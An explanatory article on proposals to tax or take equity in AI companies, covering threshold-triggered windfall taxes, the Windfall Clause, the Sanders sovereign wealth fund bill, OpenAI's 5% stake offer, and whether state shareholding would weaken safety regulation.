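# Windfall taxes on AI companies triggered by revenue or capability

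## The dispute over how the public should share in AI profits

A windfall tax is a tax on profit far above what a company needed to make its investment worthwhile. Governments have mostly imposed such taxes in wartime, or on energy companies after prices jumped. The version under discussion for artificial intelligence (AI) would start taking a share of a company's gains only once its revenue, its profit or the capability of its systems passed a set threshold.

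The main alternative to a windfall tax is public ownership. In 2026, politicians in the United States, home to most of the leading AI developers, began to argue over whether the government should tax those companies or own part of them, and the companies proposed plans of both kinds. Most people in the debate agree that the public should get something, but they disagree about how and when.

### Revenue, profit and rent in one small company

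Investors put $10 million into a hypothetical company that makes translation software. They would have invested elsewhere if they had expected a return of less than $1 million a year. In its second year, the company has revenue, or gross receipts, of $5 million, which is everything it takes in from sales before any costs. Salaries, computing and office space cost $4 million, leaving a profit of $1 million, exactly the minimum return the investors required.

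Then a rival goes out of business. Revenue jumps to $20 million while costs rise only to $5 million, so profit is $15 million. Economists call the extra $14 million economic rent, meaning the return above the minimum the investors would have accepted. The state could take half of that rent, $7 million, and the investors would still have $8 million, eight times that minimum. A tax on rent therefore need not change the decision to invest, which is why economists tend to like it. A windfall is a looser name for much the same thing. Both are harder to measure in practice than in this example. If nine in ten translation start-ups fail, the investors were counting on an occasional $15 million year to pay for the other nine, so some of the apparent rent compensated them for risk.

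The government could instead hold an equity stake, which means owning shares in the company, with or without voting rights. If the company paid out all its profit, a 5% stake would bring in $50,000 in the ordinary year and $750,000 in the good one. A 50% windfall tax on profit above $5 million would bring in nothing in the ordinary year and $5 million in the good one.

Most ownership plans give the shares to a sovereign wealth fund, which is a state-owned investment fund. The usual model is the Alaska Permanent Fund. It began with oil revenues, pays residents a dividend every year and has lately helped to support the state's budget, according to the Miami Herald's *Three ways Trump could get a stake in AI firms*. Alaska's example also shows that a fund can be combined with a tax, because a state can put money it collects from one industry into a fund that invests in something else.

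### Who proposed what

*Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, which OpenAI published in April 2026, proposes a Public Wealth Fund through which all citizens would share in growth from AI, according to the company's summary, *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*. The Decoder reported that the fund would hold long-term assets in both AI companies and the wider economy and pay its returns directly to citizens. OpenAI left open how to finance the fund, which is a large omission because buying shares with tax money is very different from receiving them as a gift from the companies.

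Besides a fund, OpenAI's paper suggested higher taxes on capital gains (the profit from selling assets such as shares) for the wealthiest, taxes related to automated labour, and corporate taxes on "sustained AI-driven returns". The last of these sounds much like a windfall tax. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", but Goldman (2026) reports that some critics saw them as a cover for "regulatory nihilism".

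A more concrete offer became public on 2 July 2026. OpenAI had proposed giving the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). A person familiar with the talks told Axios that they were very preliminary (*OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*). OpenAI wanted the other AI labs to give up similar stakes, and the deal would probably have needed an act of Congress. Tom's Hardware noted that none of Google, Meta and Anthropic had indicated that they would join.

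Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion, according to The Decoder, so the 5% stake would be worth roughly $42.5 billion on paper, or about $125 for each American. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the offer looked more like a "political move" to win favour with the administration than a real benefit to the public. The small sum per person makes that suspicion understandable, but the shares could rise in value. The government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, and by July 2026 Intel's share price had risen by nearly 400%, though chip stocks in general had also done well over that period.

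President Trump was already leaning towards ownership before the offer became public. On 5 June he told reporters, "You make them a partnership in this revolution" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Vice President JD Vance said that the president preferred equity to cash payouts. The administration by then held stakes in Intel and IBM, but it had no legal mechanism for taking stakes in AI developers (Stan, 2026, *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%*). The Intel shares came in exchange for money that Congress had already set aside for chip manufacturing. The United States also had no national fund to hold new shares, and Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, told Thomson Reuters that an executive order cannot create one. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further than the president, proposing a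 bill that would make large AI companies pay a tax of half their shares.

The best-known advocate of a tax is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In January 2026 he wrote that the obvious remedy for extreme inequality was a progressive tax. As Fortune (2026) summarised his proposal, the tax could be general or fall on the outsize profits he expected AI companies to make. He told billionaires that if they did not support a good version of the tax, they would get "a bad version designed by a mob".

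Anthropic CEO Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026) that if job losses prove large and the demand for labour falls permanently, a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) "could be financed through taxes on relevant companies" or through a higher capital gains tax. The essay was more conditional than the headlines about it. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026), for example, opens with Amodei calling on governments to tax AI companies.

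Anthropic published a policy framework alongside the essay that also makes this condition explicit. Anthropic (2026) sorted its proposals into three tiers by the severity of unemployment: about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. The "digital dividend", a payment to the public funded by taxes on the digital sector, appears only in the third tier. Other possible policies in that tier include levies on AI use, which a government might measure by computing power, revenue or tokens (the small units of text that a model processes). Anthropic wrote that it was "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for that scenario. The trigger in its plan is therefore unemployment, and an AI company could make enormous profits without setting it off.

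The first tier, which Anthropic recommends acting on now, includes a form of ownership. Anthropic wants investment accounts for every American and wants policymakers to allow equity in AI companies as one way to fund them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed some sharing of equity and some taxes, and both have been more definite about the equity.

Members of Congress have mostly looked at other kinds of tax. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) lists Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise on the energy data centres use and Representative Greg Casar's proposed tax on tokens. Either would fall on a company whether or not it made a profit. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican who co-chairs the Senate's AI caucus, objected to taxing AI at all, saying "If you start to tax it, you slow it down, and it goes elsewhere". Josh Hawley, another Republican, thought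 the effort was "not bad".

By early December 2026 none of this seems to have become law, and no outlet appears to have reported a finished deal over OpenAI's shares. OpenAI had not dropped its April ideas, but its follow-up was modest. In August, its *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced grants to 14 outside projects. The administration's most visible agreement with the industry, an accord of 29 September, seems to have been mainly about conduct. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gave its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October, *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a paper from a policy centre at Vanderbilt University, still listed both a windfall profits tax and public ownership as options for governments.

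### Why the present tax system collects so little

The federal corporate income tax takes 21% of profit, so a company without profit owes nothing, however large its revenue. Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (now part of SpaceX) pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable. This is a reply to an obvious objection to any new tax, that companies already pay one. If the translation company took in $20 million and spent $25 million, it would also owe nothing, and it could carry its $5 million loss forward and set it against most of a later year's profit. Collections from AI developers may therefore stay low for a while even after they begin to make money. At the start of 2026 profitability still looked distant, since Anthropic had told its investors that it expected to break even by the end of 2028.

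For now, most of the profits from AI go to companies that sell chips and computing power or that build AI into their existing products. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia are very profitable, and they also received a combined $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, according to figures Ramzanali cites from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a research group. Microsoft received the most, $18.7 billion, and Nvidia the least, $6.8 billion. The institute puts the effective tax rate at 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon, compared with the statutory rate of 21%.

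These rates can be misleading because one of the tax breaks behind the AI boom, bonus depreciation, lets a company deduct the cost of equipment at once instead of over the years it is in use. A company that spends heavily on data centres will show a very low tax rate this year and, other things equal, a higher one later, when it has no deductions left on those machines. To that extent, the Treasury will collect the tax later. Ramzanali also concludes that AI has "almost certainly" cost the public purse far more than it has contributed, once decades of government research spending are included. That may be right, but it depends on whether the contributions counted include the income tax that AI engineers pay on some very large salaries.

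The losses also explain part of the appeal of shares. A tax on profit currently raises nothing from OpenAI, but a 5% stake would be worth tens of billions of dollars, because share prices reflect the profits investors expect in future. Anyone who prefers the tax would have to wait for OpenAI to make a profit or tax something else.

A second weakness of the present system is its reliance on taxing wages. About three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour, chiefly income tax on pay and the payroll taxes that fund Social Security, and both Ramzanali and Anthropic note that the United States taxes income from capital more lightly than income from work. Suppose workers in a small economy earn $60 and pay 30% of it in tax, while owners of capital earn $40 and pay 15%. The state collects $18 from the workers and $6 from the owners, or $24 in all. AI then raises total income to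 $120, but wages fall to $36 and the owners get $84. The state now collects $10.80 from the workers and $12.60 from the owners, or $23.40 in all. The economy has grown by a fifth, but revenue has fallen just when more people need support. The rates are invented, but the direction holds whenever income moves from heavily taxed labour to lightly taxed capital faster than total income grows.

Such a fall in wages is much less certain. Anthropic itself observes that rapid productivity growth has historically enlarged the tax base, though it also cites early evidence of weaker job growth among entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in late May that the "jobs apocalypse" he had feared looked less likely. Alex Muresianu of the Tax Foundation, a centre-right research group, told Roll Call that the direst predictions "haven't really materialized".

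The case for a windfall tax does not depend on that forecast, though. If a few companies earned enormous profits while wages held up, there would still be rent to tax, although the money would be less urgently needed. Voters' support may not depend on labour statistics either. In an October poll that Ramzanali cites, from a group called Project 270, 64% of voters in battleground states supported new taxes on AI and big technology companies.

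When news of the 5% offer broke, Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, posted "JUST. TAX. THEM." Axios, which quoted the post, also raised the concern that a government with shares in OpenAI would have a financial interest in deciding whether to limit the release of its models. Supporters of a windfall tax triggered by a threshold say it avoids this problem, because the public would take a share of a company's gains only once they became extraordinary, and the government would hold no shares that could influence how officials judge the safety of the company's systems.

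## How a threshold-triggered windfall tax is built

Even a tax as simple as the 50% charge on the translation company's profit above $5 million requires a legislature to make five choices: what makes a company liable, what quantity to tax, what rates to set, whether the company pays in cash or shares, and who receives the payment. Two supporters of a "windfall tax" on AI may agree on only one or two of these.

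The trigger is the measured event that makes a company liable. In the example of the translation company, it was a level of profit, but it could also be a level of revenue, the capability of the company's AI systems, or something outside the company, such as the unemployment rate, as in Anthropic's policy framework. The tax base is the quantity the tax rate applies to. Profit was both the trigger and the base in the example, which is the simplest arrangement. A legislature could also use revenue to decide which companies are liable and then tax their profits.

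The rate schedule sets how much of the base the state takes, either at a flat rate or in brackets like those of an income tax. Companies normally pay tax in cash. Paying in shares requires no cash but leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The recipient might be the treasury, a sovereign wealth fund, a charity or every citizen directly. If shares go to the treasury, the government becomes a part-owner of the company, which doesn't happen if they go to a charity.

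### Kinks and notches

When the same quantity serves as trigger and base, and there is a single rate, the whole tax fits on one line:

T = r × max(0, B − K)

T is the tax owed, B the base, K the threshold and r the rate. The expression max(0, B − K) is the amount by which B exceeds K, or zero if it does not. The translation company made a profit of $15 million in its good year, so T = 0.5 × (15 − 5), or $5 million.

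Economists call this kind of threshold a kink, because a graph of tax owed against profit bends there but does not jump. The marginal rate, the share taken from the next dollar, goes from zero to 50% at the threshold, so a company that earns one dollar above it owes 50 cents.

At a notch, the total tax owed jumps as soon as profit crosses the threshold. Suppose the law took half of all profit, not just the excess, once profit passed $5 million. A company with a profit of exactly $5 million would owe nothing, while a company that earned one dollar more would owe slightly over $2.5 million. Any profit between $5 million and $10 million would leave the owners with less than if the company had stopped at $5 million. With rate r and threshold K, this range runs from K to K ÷ (1 − r), so it ends at twice the threshold for a 50% rate and ten times the threshold for a 90% rate.

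Notches are common in tax codes, as the economist Joel Slemrod showed in *Buenas notches* (2013). Under the American Saver's Credit, for example, a married couple with an income of $30,000 could claim back 50% of up to $2,000 paid into a retirement account. A couple with $30,001 could claim only 20%, so the extra dollar could cost them $600. *Behavioral Responses to Notches* describes an income tax in Pakistan in which each bracket's rate applied to all of a taxpayer's income, so the tax owed jumped at every cutoff. Slemrod concludes that notches are worse for welfare than smooth schedules unless they save administrative costs or make the tax easier to notice.

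Some notches depend on a quantity, such as income, and others on a characteristic of the thing taxed. Slemrod's example is fuel economy. The American gas guzzler tax rises in steps as a car's miles per gallon fall, and a car that misses a threshold by a tenth of a mile per gallon can incur up to $1,300 more in tax.

The distinction is useful for AI because a capability trigger produces a characteristic notch almost automatically. A model either meets the definition or does not, and the company already has profit to tax on the day it does. A revenue trigger with a profit base has a similar problem. If the translation company became liable when its revenue reached $20 million, and then owed half of its profit above $5 million, the dollar that brought its revenue to $20 million would cost it $5 million in tax.

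A legislature can soften such a jump by phasing the tax in, for example by raising the rate from zero to 50% as revenue goes from $20 million to $40 million. Congress did something similar in 2010 when it replaced a sharp income cutoff for the first-time home buyer tax credit with a gradual phase-out.

### A contract to give away a windfall

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020), written at the Centre for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford, contains the most carefully designed schedule for extreme AI profits. It proposes a contract rather than a tax. AI companies would agree, well before any of them became enormously rich, to donate part of their profits if they ever did. The paper roughly defines a windfall as an annual profit, before income tax, of at least 1% of gross world product, the total output of the world economy.

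They wanted the formula for the donation to meet six aims:

- **Transparency:** outsiders can easily check whether a company has met its obligations.
- **Scale-sensitivity:** the amount owed depends on the size of the world economy, since a profit that looks enormous today might look modest after decades of fast growth.
- **Adequacy:** the payments are large enough to make a real difference to the problems behind the clause, such as mass unemployment.
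- **Pre-windfall commitment:** a company owes small sums before it reaches a windfall. This gives everyone some practice, and a record of small payments would make it harder for the company to argue in court that it never meant to be bound.
- **Incentive alignment:** a company is always better off earning more.
- **Competitiveness:** companies that sign can still compete with companies that do not.

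O'Keefe and colleagues warn against a formula in which total obligations "jump sharply" at some point, because a company approaching that point would have a clear incentive to manoeuvre around it. Their illustration, which they did not offer as a firm proposal, uses brackets. The right-hand column below converts the brackets into dollars using the World Bank's estimate of 2025 world GDP, $118.35 trillion, as given in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World*.

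| Annual profit as a share of world product | Share of the profit in that bracket owed | Bracket in 2025 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | Up to $118 billion |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $118 billion to $1.18 trillion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $1.18 trillion to $11.8 trillion |
| Above 10% | 50% | Above $11.8 trillion |

The schedule amounts to three kinks added together. If s is a company's profit as a percentage of world product, the donation, also as a percentage of world product, is

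T = 0.01 × max(0, s − 0.1) + 0.19 × max(0, s − 1) + 0.30 × max(0, s − 10)

Each term switches on at its own threshold and adds to the marginal rate, which goes from 1% to 20% and then to 50%.

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company whose profit equals 2% of world product. It owes nothing on the first 0.1%, then 1% of the next 0.9%, and 20% of the remaining 1%. That comes to 0.009% plus 0.2%, or 0.209% of world product, about a tenth of the company's profit. At 2025 values, the company would earn $2.37 trillion and give away $247 billion.

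No company is anywhere near that. In 2018 Apple's profit was about 0.06% of gross world product, and O'Keefe and colleagues found that only Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, was above 0.1%. A company with $400 billion in profit today would owe 1% of the $281.65 billion above the first threshold, or $2.8 billion, which is 0.7% of its profit. The ordinary American corporate income tax, at the full 21%, would take $84 billion.

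The threshold also rises with world product, which was $98.8 trillion in 2021. Over the next four years, growth and inflation raised the profit at which a company begins to owe anything by almost $20 billion, without any change to the rules. Scale-sensitivity is supposed to work this way. One drawback is that if AI doubled the size of the world economy, the companies responsible could earn twice as much before they owed anything.

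The thresholds are so high mainly because companies have to agree to them. O'Keefe and colleagues estimated what signing would cost a company with, optimistically, a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion in 2060. They expected gross world product to be $268 trillion that year. At that level of earnings, the company would owe $488 billion, and they assumed it would owe the same amount every year after that, forever. Discounted at 10% a year and multiplied by the 1% chance, those payments have an expected cost of about $650 million today. That is about 60% more than the largest corporate donor gave in 2015.

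A low expected cost also makes the promise easier to defend legally. Directors of a company incorporated in Delaware, as many large American companies are, must act in the company's interests. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the promise by its expected cost on the day the directors made it. They compare it to stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options later brought Zuckerberg over $5.3 billion. A salary that large would have been absurd in 2005, but granting the options was a reasonable gamble.

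A legislature can impose a tax without companies' agreement, so it could keep the structure of this schedule and lower the thresholds. If each threshold were a tenth as high, the company with a $400 billion profit would owe about $57 billion, or 14% of its profit, and earning more would still never leave it worse off.

The other choices can be changed too. O'Keefe and colleagues thought market value (the total price of a company's shares) was a promising replacement for profit because managers cannot easily lower it without upsetting shareholders, though a company might then owe money in a year when it made no profit. They also considered payment in shares. A company could issue a nonprofit bonds that would convert into shares only if the company's profit reached windfall levels. They preferred these shares to be non-voting. The possible recipients they outlined included a fund run by experts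 in fields such as public health, a trust with every living person as an equal beneficiary, and a body that would pay for AI projects supporting the United Nations' development goals.

### Half of a company at $200 million

Senator Bernie Sanders made very different choices in the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which he introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026. The bill covers any corporation or partnership with more than $200 million in annual gross receipts from AI businesses. Related companies count as one, so splitting a business into subsidiaries would not bring it below the threshold.

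The bill lists four kinds of AI business: data centres, computing infrastructure such as chips and networking equipment, advanced robotics, and "AI services", which means developing, distributing or selling a model whose training took at least 10^25 arithmetic operations. Only this last category relates to how capable an AI system is, and it uses training compute as a proxy. A manufacturer of warehouse robots could qualify without handling a model of that size, and a large enough data centre with liquid cooling qualifies whatever its customers run in it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* counted Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft, SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic among the companies the bill would reach.

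A liable company pays in new shares, and it must issue enough for the Treasury to own 50% of the company afterwards. A company with 10 million shares must therefore issue another 10 million, because issuing 5 million would give the Treasury only a third of the new total. As the American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* points out, the company cannot pay with existing shares, so it cannot buy shares on the market and hand them over. All existing shareholders bear the cost through dilution.

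The tax has a continuing part, although Sanders calls it a one-time tax. If the company later issues a million shares to employees or investors, it must issue another million to the Treasury, so new issues cannot dilute the government's half. A company that underpays would have to raise the government's holding to 60%, which in the example means issuing 15 million new shares instead of 10 million. The penalty for failing to file a return is a flat $1 million, which is hardly a deterrent when the tax is half of the company, so the 60% rule would have to provide most of the deterrence.

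For companies with other businesses, such as Amazon, the tax would apply only to the AI part. The Senate bill gives them 90 days to split that part off into a separate company with no shared directors, joint ventures or financing. Axios doubted that a large technology company could separate its AI business from the rest, and compared the problem to telling online from offline business in 1998. If the division is arbitrary, the tax base is too, because the government gets half of a product only if it is classed as AI.

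The $200 million threshold creates a very large notch. Suppose investors value an AI company at ten times its receipts. With receipts of exactly $200 million, it is worth $2 billion and owes nothing. With one more dollar of receipts, its owners lose half of the company, or $1 billion. The company would then have to double in value for them to recover the loss. Above the threshold the rate is flat, so a company with receipts of $201 million gives up the same fraction as one with receipts of $200 billion. The bill also has no provision for returning the shares if receipts later fall below the threshold.

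The 10^25 line adds a characteristic notch to this quantity notch, because the tax owed also jumps when the computation used to train a model crosses that line. A company might earn $300 million a year from AI, all of it by selling access to its own model. It owes nothing if it trained the model with 9 × 10^24 operations, but half of its shares if it used just over 10^25.

By the six aims of the Windfall Clause, the bill does well on adequacy. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the senator's press release, gives the fund's expected size in its title. The bill also does fairly well on transparency, at least for companies that do nothing but AI, because receipts are easier to check than profits. It fails on incentive alignment, and it has no scale-sensitivity because the $200 million is not adjusted for inflation or growth.

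It is also doubtful that the bill taxes a windfall. A company with receipts of $250 million and costs of $400 million has no profit, let alone an extraordinary one, but it would still owe half of its shares. In a Senate speech that Thomson Reuters quoted, Sanders said the tax was "not on the profits" of the largest AI companies but on something more valuable. Payment in shares makes such a tax feasible, because a company that is losing money can still issue stock. A cash tax of the same value would bankrupt many of the companies that had to pay it.

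The shares would go to a new sovereign wealth fund inside the Treasury. Congress could spend 5% of the fund's average market value each year, less running costs, on direct payments to Americans and on needs such as health care and housing. If the fund averaged $7 trillion, that would be up to $350 billion a year, or roughly $1,000 per person. But the bill bars payouts that would require the fund to sell its shares, and Axios noted that it does not specify another source of money. Dividends are the obvious source, but companies that lose money rarely pay them.

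*Sam Altman's $42 Billion Offer to Make Washington Stop Asking Questions*, a July 2026 essay from The State of AI, nevertheless classes the Sanders bill among "windfall taxes triggered at revenue or capability thresholds". The bill's trigger fits that description, since a company owes nothing until its receipts pass a threshold, and for AI services a measure of computing matters as well. But the essay recommends such taxes as an alternative to government shareholding, which it calls close to the worst mechanism available, and the bill would give the government half of every liable company, with votes and seats on the board.

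So the essay's recommendation only makes sense for a tax that companies pay in cash, or in shares that go to someone other than the state. Sanders could have kept his trigger and avoided state ownership by taxing, say, half of each liable company's AI profits above a set amount. That tax would raise nothing from companies without profits, which is presumably one reason he did not choose it.

### When the promise becomes a law

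In 1946 Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, a mining company in the Belgian Congo, had made so much money from uranium for the atomic bomb that it began to worry about criticism and nationalisation. It offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 dollars. According to O'Keefe and colleagues, the governor declined it to avoid drawing attention to the size of the company's profits. They cite the case as a precedent, though it is a slightly odd one for a voluntary scheme because the company ended up paying nothing.

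A contract covers only the companies that sign it, and the ones most likely to earn a windfall have the most to lose by signing. O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that a company's willingness to sign is evidence that it does not expect a windfall soon. They also worry that investors would prefer competitors that had not signed. A statute solves both problems for the companies it covers, because they cannot opt out and their domestic rivals face the same rates. But a national tax mostly benefits that country's citizens, whereas a contract can make the whole world the beneficiary. The United States could send the revenue abroad, but it is hard to imagine Congress voting to do so on a large scale.

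Enforcement changes even more, because the charity or trust that expected the donation would have to take one of the richest companies in history to court. *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, an analysis of English contract law by a law student, argues that breaking the promise would often be the rational choice. A company that keeps the promise certainly pays, for example, 10% of its future profits above some level, while a company that breaks it pays at most that amount plus legal fees, and only if it loses in court. A judge asked to award damages before the windfall had arrived might dismiss it as "remote speculation" and award very little.

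The judge could instead order the company to keep its promise, but English courts will not normally do this if the company promised a pure gift, or if the order would break a contract with a third party who had bought the technology in good faith. The student therefore recommends a promise of shares, because the courts treat some shares as unique assets that money cannot replace. A tax authority can assess the debt itself, add penalties and seize assets, so if a statute replaces the promise, there is much less need to take shares for ease of enforcement.

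O'Keefe and colleagues are more confident about American law. They expect courts to treat the promise as binding, and they think shareholders would have only about three years from the signing to challenge it. They concede that people might comply better with a tax, given the state's resources and powers.

A statute would not remove the incentive to escape, though. In a 2020 critique, later posted as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike thought that a company that had signed the clause and went on to make $11 trillion a year could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on legal fees in a single year to get out of it. That figure is too high for this version of the clause, since the company would owe about $2 trillion under the illustrative brackets and 2025 world product, but avoiding a $2 trillion bill would still justify heavy legal spending. Leike added that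 big internet companies already behave this way to escape taxes.

The two arrangements also differ in who can change the terms. A company and a charity can amend their contract only if both agree, so a company that signed the illustrative clause would know that it could never owe more than half of any additional dollar under it. The company would have no such protection from the state, because a private contract cannot override a tax. O'Keefe and colleagues suggested that an independent body might decide when a tax was good enough to replace the clause. In a shorter 2019 version of the proposal, O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues said that taxation "might be overall preferable".

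A legislature can raise the tax rate or lower the threshold at any time without the company's consent. It can also cut the rate or raise the threshold, and a company earning a trillion dollars a year could spend heavily on lobbying for that. This risk seems to be the best argument for a contract, which would fix the terms before anyone knew which company would get rich. A legislature could also pass a tax that early, but a later legislature could repeal it.

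Legislators can also let an official change the threshold. The Senate bill requires the Treasury secretary to adjust the 10^25 threshold every year, in coordination with the commerce secretary, so that it stays equivalent as training becomes more efficient. Experts could reasonably disagree about how much efficiency had improved in a given year, and the secretary's estimate would determine which companies owed half of their shares, without requiring a vote in Congress.

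## Why a government that owns shares may regulate less freely

OpenAI offered the government 5% of the company and Senator Sanders wants half, but either plan would make the United States a part-owner of companies whose most powerful products it also reviews for safety. Critics think the two roles conflict. Their argument has four steps:

1. A government that owns shares in a company gains when the company's value rises and loses when it falls.
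2. Safety regulation sometimes lowers a company's value.
3. Officials who expect the government to lose money on a decision are less likely to make it.
4. So a government that owns shares regulates the company less strictly than it otherwise would.

The first two steps are mostly arithmetic. The hard part is the claim about how officials behave.

Nat Purser, who advises on AI policy at the advocacy group Public Knowledge, fears that the government would become less willing to enforce safety rules if enforcement reduced the value of its own investment. *The Shareholder's Brake*, in the newsletter scenarica, reports this concern and expands on it. It argues that the regulator and the shareholder of a bank or an oil field both want a healthy business. Alaska, for example, never had to decide whether its oil was too dangerous to sell. But a regulator of advanced AI may have to hold back a product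 that would sell very well.

After the 2008 financial crisis, the US Treasury owned most of General Motors while the government also wrote fuel-economy rules, which can cost a carmaker money. Officials who review one AI model after another would face this conflict between owning a company and regulating it much more often.

Morin (2026) objects more simply that ethics rules exist to stop regulated companies from giving valuable property to their supervisors. The comparison is imperfect, because officials do not personally profit when their government accepts shares, as a bank inspector who accepted them would. The Sanders bill guards against personal conflicts of interest by barring the people who would run its fund, and their spouses and dependants, from owning any part of a liable AI company.

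The State of AI adds that the government is also an important customer of these companies, and that its shareholding would make their safety claims less credible. People can trust a company's test results because someone with no stake in the outcome could check them. If the main checker owned shares, even an honest company would struggle to prove that its tests were rigorous. This worry is reasonable, but the essay overstates it by concluding that nobody would be left to check, since foreign governments and private evaluators would still own no shares.

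### What a delay would cost the public

The government has already made the kind of decision the critics have in mind. In June 2026 OpenAI's new model, GPT-5.6, crossed the company's high-risk threshold for cyber capability. The White House asked OpenAI to slow the launch, and the company gave the model to about 20 vetted partners while the government reviewed it. An executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June allows officials to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. According to scenarica, OpenAI complied but said it did not want this to become the default.

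The State of AI reported that in the same month, the government ordered Anthropic to disable its newest models worldwide over security concerns, and later allowed them back. The government owned no part of either company, so both cases show what officials will do when it has no investment to protect. The next such decision might have been different, since the White House was discussing a stake with OpenAI while still deciding when the company could release its strongest models widely, according to Axios.

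Investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. If a safety review cut that value by 10%, a public fund with a 5% stake would lose $4.26 billion.

A short review would probably cost much less. If a review delays all of OpenAI's future profits by 30 days, and investors discount future profits at 10% a year, the company's value falls by about 0.8%, which costs the fund about $330 million. A six-month delay lowers the value by nearly 5% and costs the fund about $2 billion. The loss would reach 10% only if investors also expected customers to leave for rivals or the government to be stricter with later models.

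The effect of a fall in share prices depends heavily on the size of the public holding. The table below shows how a 10% fall would affect three holdings. The last column applies the Sanders bill's 5% limit on yearly spending and assumes that the fall lasts all year.

| Public holding | Value before the fall | Loss | Loss per American | Cut in yearly spending limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $42.6 billion | $4.26 billion | $13 | $213 million |
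| 50% of OpenAI | $426 billion | $42.6 billion | $125 | $2.1 billion |
| The whole Sanders fund | $7 trillion | $700 billion | $2,060 | $35 billion |

A loss of $13 per person hardly seems enough to sway a president, but a $35 billion cut in what Congress may spend each year, about $100 per person, might well sway Congress. Only a rule that lowered the value of the whole industry, such as a strict licensing requirement, would cause a loss that large.

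The loss might also be invisible at first. Under the U.S. Senate bill, the Treasury would value shares without a market price by the latest transaction, an appraisal or another reasonable method, and would have to revalue them only once a year. While OpenAI remained private, the loss from a three-week delay might never appear in the fund's accounts, whereas if its shares traded on an exchange, the price could fall on the day of the announcement.

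A simple rule shows when a loss would change a decision. An official with no shares to consider delays a release if

D > C

where D is the expected damage that the delay prevents and C is what the delay costs customers. Now suppose the government owns a fraction s of the company, the delay lowers the company's value by L, and the official gives the fund's loss a weight of w. The official then delays only if

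D > C + w × s × L

If a model has a 1% chance of enabling a cyberattack that would cost $500 billion, and a delay would prevent the attack, D is $5 billion. If the delay costs customers $2 billion, an official whose government owns no shares orders it. With a 5% stake, a 10% fall in OpenAI's value and a weight of 1, the right-hand side rises to $6.26 billion, so the official allows the release. If the delay lasts 30 days and the fund loses $330 million, the right-hand side is $2.33 billion and the official orders the delay. A small stake therefore changes only fairly close decisions. A 50% stake with the same 10% fall adds $42.6 billion to the right-hand side, which would change many decisions that are not close.

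Officials have some reason to count the fund's loss, since the public bears it, but the loss to society as a whole may be much smaller. Much of L may be business that moves to a rival, which hurts OpenAI's shareholders far more than society. Officials may also give the fund's loss too much weight because it is easier to measure. As scenarica points out, a fund manager can put a number on the cost of caution, but nobody can observe the attack that a delay prevented.

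### How regulators have treated companies their governments own

If officials ignored the fund's loss, w would be zero and ownership would not harm regulation. Some of the best evidence that w is above zero comes from European telephone companies.

When European countries opened their telephone markets to competition, many governments still owned shares in the former monopoly. New companies had to pay it to connect calls to its customers, and regulators controlled the price. A high price helped the old company and its shareholders at the new companies' expense. Edwards and Waverman (2006) found in *The Effects of Public Ownership and Regulatory Independence on Regulatory Outcomes* that public ownership of the old company raised these prices in the European Union. They suggest that governments influenced regulation in favour of companies in which they were "substantially invested". They also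 found that rules protecting the regulator's independence from the government reduced this effect.

*Regulatory capture* occurs when a regulator serves the companies it oversees. *Regulation and state ownership* (2005) examined European telecommunications from 2000 to 2004 and reports only "weak evidence" of capture, in the form of more favourable connection prices for fully or partly state-owned companies. The effect weakened as countries introduced more independent regulation.

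These two papers come close to testing the critics' claim, because the government had money at stake in a regulatory decision. But they measured prices, and an official who sets a connection charge slightly too high takes little personal risk. An official who approves a dangerous AI model could be blamed for a disaster, which is a strong reason for caution whoever owns the shares. The results are more directly relevant to competition. A government with shares in the leading AI companies might protect them from new rivals, since losing customers to a rival would make OpenAI's shares less valuable to the fund.

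American environmental laws that protect health and safety apply the same rules to public and private facilities that do nearly identical work, so researchers can compare how regulators treat the two. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2015) made this comparison for 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and for 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. Its regressions controlled for factors such as past violations and local poverty, and for differences between states and years.

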